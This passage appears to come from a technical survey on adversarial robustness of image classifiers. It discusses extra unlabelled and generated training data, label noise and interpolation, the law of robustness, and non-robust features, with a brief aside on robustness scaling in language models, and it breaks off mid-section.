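Photographs are much easier to collect than to label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that improving robustness may not require more human labels, since a network can learn to keep its output constant around an image without being given the correct label. An ordinarily trained network is also accurate enough to label most of the images correctly. The researchers first trained such a network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to label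 500,000 similar images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that contains CIFAR-10. They then trained a second network on all 550,000 images with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much the output can change within the perturbation budget.

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the final network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues could devise, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier TRADES network, which was trained without the extra images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later lowered the final network's robust accuracy to 59.5%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers under standard conditions.

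In the same experiment, Carmon and colleagues trained another network on the same additional images with the ordinary objective. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, but its robust accuracy was 0%, so eleven times as many images produced no measurable robustness at this budget. This agrees with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, in which a larger training set does not cure the fragility of ordinary training. More data does make plain averaging robust in the Gaussian model, because the average happens to converge to the robust direction, but neural networks trained on photographs evidently do not work that way.

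Extra training images could have a small effect even if robust accuracy stays at zero. If they doubled every margin from 1/255 to 2/255, an attack with a budget of 8/255 would still succeed every time. Measuring margins directly could reveal such a change, but the change would be too small to make the network robust.

The images mattered much more than their labels. On SVHN, adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% against perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with guessed labels raised it to 86.0%, and replacing the guesses with the true labels added only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images beat one trained with all 50,000 labels but no unlabelled images.

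Returns diminished quickly. The first 100,000 unlabelled images provided about half the benefit of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that the training settings may have distorted this trend. The gain also depends on how closely the new images resemble the old ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points from enlarging the unlabelled set from 200,000 to 500,000 images, but notes that the search finds fewer images of the right classes as it goes on. Irrelevant images reduce the gain, but in tests by Carmon and colleagues the method still helped when only half of the unlabelled images were relevant.

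Carmon and colleagues tried two popular kinds of data augmentation, which train the network on altered copies of each image, and got essentially no improvement in robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that augmentation could help significantly when combined with weight averaging, which uses the average of a network's coefficients over many training steps. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the training method.

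### Images generated from the same training set

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set without outside data. They took image generators trained only on its 50,000 images, produced a million new images with each, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000. The best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. Its images raised the robust accuracy of a wide network from 54.4% to 60.7%. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the baseline varied by only about 0.4 points over ten training runs. Longer training is not a plausible explanation either, because they kept to about 19,000 weight updates.

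Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator as an intermediate step. If 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had contained too little information for a robust accuracy above 54%, generated images could not have raised it to 61%. The original images therefore held more usable information than adversarial training had extracted from them. At least part of the apparent shortage of examples was a shortage of points at which to apply the robust objective, rather than of information about the classes.

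Even very crude images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Mixing one of these with every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Augmentation produces realistic images, but they add little. For 90% of the images made by *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images, the closest match was in the original training set. Images from the diffusion model were about equally likely to have their closest match in the training set and in the test set (29% each), so they covered parts of the distribution that the training images had missed.

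The labels could again be rough. With a labelling network that was only 74% accurate, the generated images still lifted robust accuracy to 58.2%.

Generated images helped much less on ImageNet, which already has more than a million training photographs. They raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%, with a budget of 4/255. A smaller gain would be expected if the number of images limits CIFAR-10 more than ImageNet. But the ImageNet experiment was also short for such a large dataset, so the result is weak evidence that more images would not help.

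Later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used better generators and up to 50 million synthetic images. The following results, from Gowal and colleagues and RobustBench, are all for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
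| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Data accounts for a large part of the 13.6-point rise, but probably not all of it, because the training recipe also changed between these studies. The network that used 100 million images trained for five times as long as the one that used a million. The last two rows suggest that image quality can matter more than quantity.

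### How far more data could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is just a matter of scale. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million coefficients, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. The simplest one that allows for image quality has the form

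L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of coefficients, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. B and E become smaller as the generated images become more realistic. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E, remains however large both become.

According to these formulas, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With good images, the number of coefficients and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much computation, both should be about three times larger. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction with a network of 79 million coefficients, which reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for a network more than three times its size that had used the same amount of computation.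 Their largest training run used 300 million synthetic images and reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the study's best network needed. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the fit relies on networks trained with at most 100 million images. A new design or training method could also change the constants, so the forecast applies only to the methods of 2024.

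Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, the three gave the original label to about 64% of them. Some of the images looked like another class, and others no longer showed anything clearly. If people recognised all the attacked images that did not fool the network, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

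The agreement between the two figures could easily be a coincidence. Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the images were altered to fool the network, not people. Images altered to fool human vision might lower the researchers' score further. The individual images are more informative than the average. Using the answers of the three researchers and the language model GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. Leaving those out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, were still recognisable but fooled a network trained on hundreds of millions of images.

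The record has barely changed since. In April 2026 the same network still led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10. A variant called MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the higher figure. An ordinarily trained network in the same table has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

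Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each. The best robust accuracy on it is 42.7%, according to RobustBench, also using 50 million synthetic images for training. For ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of 46.7% over 30 robust models. Their average clean accuracy was 73.1%, 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

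### When more data makes things worse

Some theoretical results seem to point the other way. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) showed that additional examples can widen the gap in clean test performance between adversarially trained and ordinarily trained models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) showed that more data can even worsen the adversarially trained model's clean performance. The outcome depends on the strength of the attacker.

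A small calculation in the Gaussian model shows how this happens. Take a linear classifier whose coefficients must lie between −1 and 1, and a loss equal to minus the score of the correct label. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. Adversarial training then minimises

−w·u + ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The solution sets wⱼ to the sign of uⱼ if |uⱼ| is larger than ε, and to zero otherwise. The classifier therefore drops every input whose measured signal is no larger than the attacker's budget, ε, while ordinary training keeps them all. Suppose the true signal in each input is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 1.5. The table gives each input's average contribution to the correct score on clean test data, where 1 is the best possible.

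| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With few examples, noise makes some inputs look stronger than the attacker, so adversarial training keeps them. With more examples, it correctly drops these inputs, though they would have been useful on clean data. If the attacker's budget were 0.5 instead, every input would be strong enough to keep, and the two methods would converge as the number of examples grew.

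The harm therefore occurs when the attacker can cancel out the signal. In this example, robust classification is then impossible with any amount of data, because the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable by shifting both onto the same centre. The calculation also measures an unusual loss that rewards ever larger scores. Accuracy could hold up for longer, since a few surviving coefficients may be enough to classify correctly when there are many inputs. The calculation concerns clean performance, so it does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy needs more examples.

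On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, extra images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, unlike in the harmful case. Clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 93.3% for the WideResNet-70-16 networks. A much larger budget might give a different result.

### Size and data in language models

Language models provide another test of scale, because they learn from far more data than any image classifier on these benchmarks. The comparison is loose because an attacker on a language model changes or adds text, which has no natural equivalent of a small change in every pixel. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared models of many sizes from several families on classification tasks. Among models without training aimed specifically at safety or robustness, larger ones were not consistently more robust.

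Once adversarial training began, larger models did need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation that they used more overall. Attackers also succeeded more often as they used more computation, against both defended and undefended models. For the models in the study, the attackers' advantage grew faster than adversarial training could offset it, although Howe and colleagues think the balance might eventually shift towards the defender as adversarially trained models become larger.

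## Do wrong labels and poor examples make networks fragile?

Training sets contain wrong labels, known as label noise. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog", a network with enough coefficients can learn to answer "dog" for that photograph, because doing so lowers its training loss. A model that fits every training example, including the wrongly labelled ones, interpolates the data. Interpolation often reduces clean accuracy only slightly, and researchers call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet, a common type of network, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Robust accuracy can suffer even where clean accuracy does not, because an attacker can push nearby inputs towards a mislabelled example.

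### How a wrong label endangers its neighbours

The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose the inputs are points on a long line, the correct label is A everywhere, and there is a training example at every whole number. Each example has a 5% chance of having the wrong label, B. If the example at 17 is mislabelled and its neighbours are labelled correctly, the classifier labels every point between 16.5 and 17.5 as B. Regions labelled B cover about 5% of the line, so the clean error is about 5%.

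An attacker who can move each input by up to 2 will succeed from any point within 2.5 of a wrongly labelled example, since the pocket extends 0.5 to either side. A typical point has five training examples within that distance, and the chance that at least one is wrongly labelled is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The table shows this chance for denser training sets.

| Training examples per unit of length | Clean error, 5% of labels wrong | Error under attack, 5% wrong | Error under attack, 1% wrong |
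|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 37% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 88% | 34% |

More data makes this classifier less robust, because the noise rate stays the same while the pockets move closer together. Wrong labels do this harm when the classifier fits them. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest examples errs only where at least three of the five are wrong. With one example per unit and 5% noise, its clean error is about 0.1% and its error under attack is below 0.6%. But it doesn't interpolate, because the vote overrides most of the wrong labels.

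### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a similar result for every model that interpolates, whatever its design. In a simplified form, suppose that k separate balls of radius ρ each contain an equal share of the data and together contain a share c. All the points in a ball have the same correct label, and each training label is flipped with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

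m ≥ (k / ηc) · log(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a wrongly labelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can reach an error from anywhere in it. The error under attack is therefore at least c. With 100 balls that contain 90% of the data, a noise rate of 1% and δ = 1%, about 102,000 examples are enough. Only about 1,000 of them need to be wrong to put 90% of all inputs at risk. The clean error can meanwhile be zero, because a model could in principle give the wrong answer only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples.

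Sanyal and colleagues tested this idea on a toy version of MNIST. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, added random pixel noise to make 4,000 training examples, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network on these examples and attacked it with PGD, using an L∞ budget of 64/255. With little pixel noise, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. With moderate noise, it could tell the examples apart, and as it began to memorise the wrong labels, its error under attack rose rapidly while its clean error stayed very low.

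In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples also lay close to wrongly labelled training examples of the opposite class, as the explanation predicts. There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. Memorising the wrong labels therefore caused most of the vulnerability in this toy problem, and stopping training early reduced it.

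Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, where they used three convolutional designs and gave a share of the training images random labels. As that share grew, the error under attack rose steeply, while the clean error rose much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate figures for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. An L∞ budget of about 0.004, or 1/255, was enough to raise the error to 80% when 10% of the labels were random, and a budget of 0.001 was enough when 70% were.

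These experiments change the labels but keep the images and training method fixed, so they are good evidence that label noise contributes to vulnerability. They are weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, where labelling mistakes are usually rarer and not spread at random.

### Why real labelling mistakes do less harm

The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues requires dense balls of data that contain only one class, and real images may not form such balls. Paleka and Sanyal removed this requirement. Choose any bounded, closed region of the input space that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If each label is flipped independently with probability η and

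m ≥ (8N / μη) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the m examples has an error of at least μ/4 under attacks of size ρ. The theorem is for two classes, but it makes no assumption about the type of model or how it was trained.

A guarantee this general requires an enormous number of examples. An L∞ ball is a cube, with sides of 0.2 for a budget of 0.2. Covering the whole space of MNIST images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ of these cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The region that real digits occupy needs fewer, but Paleka and Sanyal estimate that no realistic reduction would explain the CIFAR-10 results. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a suitable classifier can fit a number of noisy examples that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust to almost any attack within a fixed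 budget.

Networks must therefore react to wrong labels more strongly than interpolation requires. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possible reason with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier could fit a wrong label by changing its answer only at that point. It could also give the wrong answer throughout a wide region just above the line that touches the line only at the mislabelled example. The clean error would barely change, but a small change to any correctly labelled point under the region could cause an error. A wrong label can also tilt the whole decision boundary, bringing it closer to examples far from the mislabelled one.

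The harm a wrong label does also depends on which image has it. Suppose half of the images belong to a few common types and the other half to a great many rare types. A wrong label on a common type endangers more images because more images resemble it. Paleka and Sanyal proved for a simple dataset of this kind that wrong labels confined to the rare types can be nearly harmless, although the same number spread evenly over all the images guarantees substantial vulnerability. Spreading them evenly is close to the worst case. If the attacker can change each image twice as much and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor, evenly spread wrong labels do at least half as much harm as ones placed deliberately to do damage.

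To study which images people mislabel, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by a majority vote of three people per image. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Networks that fit these labels exactly were more robust than networks that fit labels with the same number of random mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images people mislabelled were also more unusual than average, which fits the explanation about rare types.

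### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

A network that resists perturbations around its correctly labelled images has less room for small regions where it predicts the wrong label, so adversarial training should discourage it from memorising wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several genuine labelling mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that ordinary networks had fitted but that networks trained adversarially with PGD or TRADES had not. However, they found these mistakes by inspecting the training images that the adversarially trained networks got wrong, so they would have missed any mistake that those networks had fitted.

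Their controlled experiment avoids this problem, but its result is less impressive. They gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 9,000 images. About 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since a random label is correct one time in ten. An ordinarily trained network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 examples, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

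Adversarial training also leaves some correctly labelled images unfitted. An unusual cat can differ from the other cats in the training set as much as a mislabelled dog does. Sanyal and colleagues compared images by their memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training set. Unusual images have high scores because a network can learn little about them from the other images. In CIFAR-10, the images that were fitted by ordinary training but not by adversarial training had higher scores than average.

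This lowers clean accuracy, because the test set contains unusual images too. In several cases, an unfitted training image closely resembled a test image that the adversarially trained network got wrong and the ordinary one got right. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 network fitted 99.98% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a clean test accuracy of 95.3%. After adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1, it fitted 86.0%, with a clean test accuracy of 81.6%. The rare images explain some of this loss, but the experiment does not measure how much.

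Imperfect labels do not necessarily cancel the benefits of adversarial training. The generated images that Gowal and colleagues used still helped when their labels were rough. The final network probably had little chance to memorise each mistake, because it trained on a million new images for a limited number of updates.

### The law of robustness

Label noise also limits how smooth an interpolating model can be. Smoothness can be measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a classifier gives an input a score of +1 and changes its answer at zero, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1/L. A small L therefore guarantees robustness wherever the scores are not close to zero.

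Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p coefficients that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have an L2 Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

√(nd/p).

Here "fits" means that the model's average squared error on the training set is clearly below the noise level, the error that even the best possible predictor makes on new data. The theorem requires three assumptions. First, some of the variation in the labels is unpredictable from the inputs. Second, the model's output changes smoothly with its coefficients, which are not extremely large. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

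The proof is easiest to follow with labels of +1 and −1 chosen by coin toss. Isoperimetry makes it hard for a smooth function to be +1 at many random inputs and −1 at many others. A function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p coefficients can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. At least one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

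For MNIST, n is 60,000 and d is 784, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and scaling the images to a length of about 1, the law gives the following values:

| Coefficients p | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 470,000 | 10 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

A model with about as many coefficients as examples can fit the data, but it must be steep somewhere. A smooth fit needs about d times as many coefficients, where d is the dimension of the inputs. That many is also enough for points spread over a sphere, because the model can place a smooth bump at each training example, with the example's label as its height. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its height.

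Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 coefficients and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts that a robust fit needs 1 to 10 million coefficients. A similar estimate for ImageNet gave 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion "highly speculative", and the comparison mixes L2 theory with L∞ experiments.

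The law gives a necessary condition for robustness, but meeting it does not guarantee robustness. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, much wider networks were about as fragile as narrow ones. The law does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that this agrees with Rice and colleagues' observation that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

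The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the average L2 margin. It proves, under similar assumptions, that the average margin of a classifier which fits noisy data is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. With as many coefficients as examples, that is about 1/√d, or 1/28 of an image's length for MNIST. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, margins grew as networks became wider. Its main theorem applies to a finite set of possible classifiers, and its extension to ordinary networks uses the margin between the output scores instead.

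Much of the law's strength comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) studied the law without that assumption. More, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Order Matter* that for arbitrary bounded data, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is only of order n^(1/d). For MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The law also restricts the size of the coefficients, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the case without that restriction.

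All these results describe how a model fits its training set, whereas robust accuracy is about new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, and More and colleagues made a start on it. Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant L fits all its training labels exactly. An attack of size ρ can change its output by at most Lρ, so its squared loss on attacked training examples is at most (Lρ)². On new examples, its loss is at least the variance σ² of the unpredictable part of the labels. The gap between the two is therefore at least

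σ² − (Lρ)².

If the labels are +1 or −1 and 5% of them are flipped, σ² is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.18. But the bound is largest when ρ is zero, so it mainly reflects that a model can memorise random labels in the training set but cannot predict them in new data.

More and colleagues then asked how steep a model with such a gap must be. For the class of all bounded smooth functions, the required steepness was again of order n^(1/d). For only those functions with a small loss under attack, it also depended on the attacker's budget. Their work is purely theoretical, uses squared loss, and gives bounds that do not include the number of coefficients. It therefore does not show that a network large enough to satisfy Bubeck and Sellke's law will be robust on new images.

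### Poor examples with correct labels

Labels that are correct but too coarse can also make a network less robust. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the hundred detailed classes of CIFAR-100, then added up its scores within each broader group of classes. This network was more robust at every perturbation size they tested than one trained directly on the broad groups. They found the same with a subset of ImageNet, where one group, for example, contained six breeds of dog. Training on detailed labels may force a network to learn features that it could otherwise ignore.

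Images can also be blurred, ambiguous or otherwise hard to learn from. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters for Adversarial Training*, judged the quality of each image by how a network learned it during adversarial training. Removing the low-quality images greatly reduced robust overfitting. However, a measure based on how a network learns an image cannot easily distinguish a bad photograph from a good one of something rare, and removing the good ones may reduce clean accuracy.

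Overlap between classes limits how robust any classifier can be. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, where no classifier can label both correctly. Sanyal and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain why ordinary networks fail under small perturbations.

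Even without overlap, the distribution of pixel values affects robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, smoothed the MNIST digits and made the colours in CIFAR-10 more extreme, in both the training and test sets. The pictures kept their meaning, and ordinary networks reached similar clean accuracy on each version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks differed considerably. Robust accuracy therefore depends partly on the dataset, even when the labels and the task stay the same. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) treats label quality as one of several properties of data that affect robustness, alongside the number of examples, their dimension and density, and the separation between classes.

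### Do networks trained on clean labels stay vulnerable?

Label noise is unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, because standard datasets contain few wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They estimated that 0.15% of the test labels in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and about 6% in ImageNet were wrong. If the CIFAR-10 training set has the same error rate as its test set, about 270 of its 50,000 labels are wrong. Yet an ordinary network trained on this set has a robust accuracy of about 0% at a budget of 8/255.

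Paleka and Sanyal's comparison of human and original labels suggests that those 270 mistakes do not each endanger a large part of the input space. Replacing the human labels, about 9% of which were wrong, with the original ones removed most of the label noise but barely improved robustness. For the remaining mistakes to matter much, removing the last half a per cent would have to help far more than removing the first eight or so did. They could in principle be unusually harmful, which could be tested directly by correcting them, retraining the network and measuring its margins again. Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, but they did not run that test.

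Synthetic data avoid the uncertainty, because the experimenter knows every label. Sanyal and colleagues trained three small networks on two-dimensional clusters and compared them with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The networks' boundaries were simpler than the classifier's and passed much closer to the data. The fragile networks in Frei and colleagues' theorem are also trained only on correct labels. Adversarial examples can therefore arise without label noise, although memorising enough of it makes a network considerably more vulnerable.

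## Do networks learn fragile patterns that are really in the data?

A network can learn fragile patterns even from clear, correctly labelled photographs. Suppose a texture too faint for people to see appears more often in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network that uses the texture will classify new photographs better, so learning it is not overfitting. But an attacker can change the network's answer from "cat" to "dog" by altering the texture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard image datasets contain such patterns and that adversarial examples exploit them.

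### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. A useful feature is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every input to make y f(x) as small as possible:

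average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered inputs but fails this test. Suppose each input consists of 1,001 numbers. The first equals the label y 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other thousand is 0.1y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but averaging all thousand cancels most of the noise. The table shows what an L∞ attack of 0.2 does to each feature.

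| Feature | Accuracy when used alone | Average of y f(x) | Average of y f(x) under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one strong number | 90% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The average of the thousand weak numbers | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Ordinary training does not account for the last column. It favours the average of the weak numbers because that feature is more accurate, and the resulting classifier fails under attack.

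### Removing the fragile patterns from the images

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used networks to select them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and took the values in its last hidden layer as the robust features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same last-layer values as x, and gave it x's label. Patterns that don't affect these values still came from the random image, so they should carry no information about the new label.

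As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network. The images in this dataset still look mostly like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person. They then trained networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an L2 attack.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
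|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a less fragile network than usual. Networks of other designs gave the same result, so the robust dataset did not simply encode the weights of the network that produced it.

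However, the gain is much smaller than that from adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and found robust accuracies of 18.9% for an L2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% for an L∞ budget of 4/255, which permits L2 changes of up to 0.87. They call the robustness false, but their L2 figure is close to the original 21.9%, so gradient masking does not account for the robustness. The training recipe also matters, since the L2 figure fell to 8.2% without random flips and crops of the training images.

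### Teaching a network with adversarial examples

The non-robust dataset suggests that fragile patterns are enough for good clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a wrong class, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. They limited each perturbation to 0.5 in the L2 norm, or about 2/255 per colour value on average, so the new labels look wrong to a person.

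When they chose the target classes at random, a new network trained on these images was 63.3% accurate on the original test set, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have contained information about the real classes, but that information need not have been fragile. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that PGD also adds faint traces of robust features, which explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

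A stricter version of the experiment guards against this. Ilyas and colleagues labelled every image with the next class in the list, so perturbed birds were labelled "cat" and perturbed cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes would classify a bird as a cat. The trained network instead gave the correct class for 43.7% of the original test images and the next class for only 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% in the next class. Small changes evidently could not alter the features that the adversarially trained network used, so the visible shapes were the best guide to the labels.

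The 43.7% accuracy is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents of the training sample, because such accidents would not help a new network classify test images. This result counts against Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples are essentially a symptom of overfitting, at least for perturbations found by PGD.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input altered to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found this even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, where the perturbations caused far more errors than random noise of the same size.

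Purely random overfitting cannot easily explain this. The two halves contain different images, so their accidental patterns should differ, and a perturbation aimed at one network's mistakes should affect the other only as random noise would. Non-robust features offer a simple explanation, because they belong to the distribution that both halves come from. Both networks therefore learn them, and an attacker who alters them fools both.

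Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the images they had made with a ResNet-50 and given "next class" labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ordinary adversarial examples made with the ResNet-50. This relationship fits the theory, but it is based on only five designs.

Transfer alone does not prove that the shared patterns are useful. Vardi and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained on the same data can share a harmful perturbation even if the labels are random and no pattern predicts them. Networks can share a weakness because they learned from their data by the same training method. The evidence that the patterns also predict real labels comes from the relabelling experiments.

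### Adversarial examples with nothing useful in them

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using shared patterns. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starts. His attack minimised

J(target network, x, wrong label) + average of J(other networks, x, true label).

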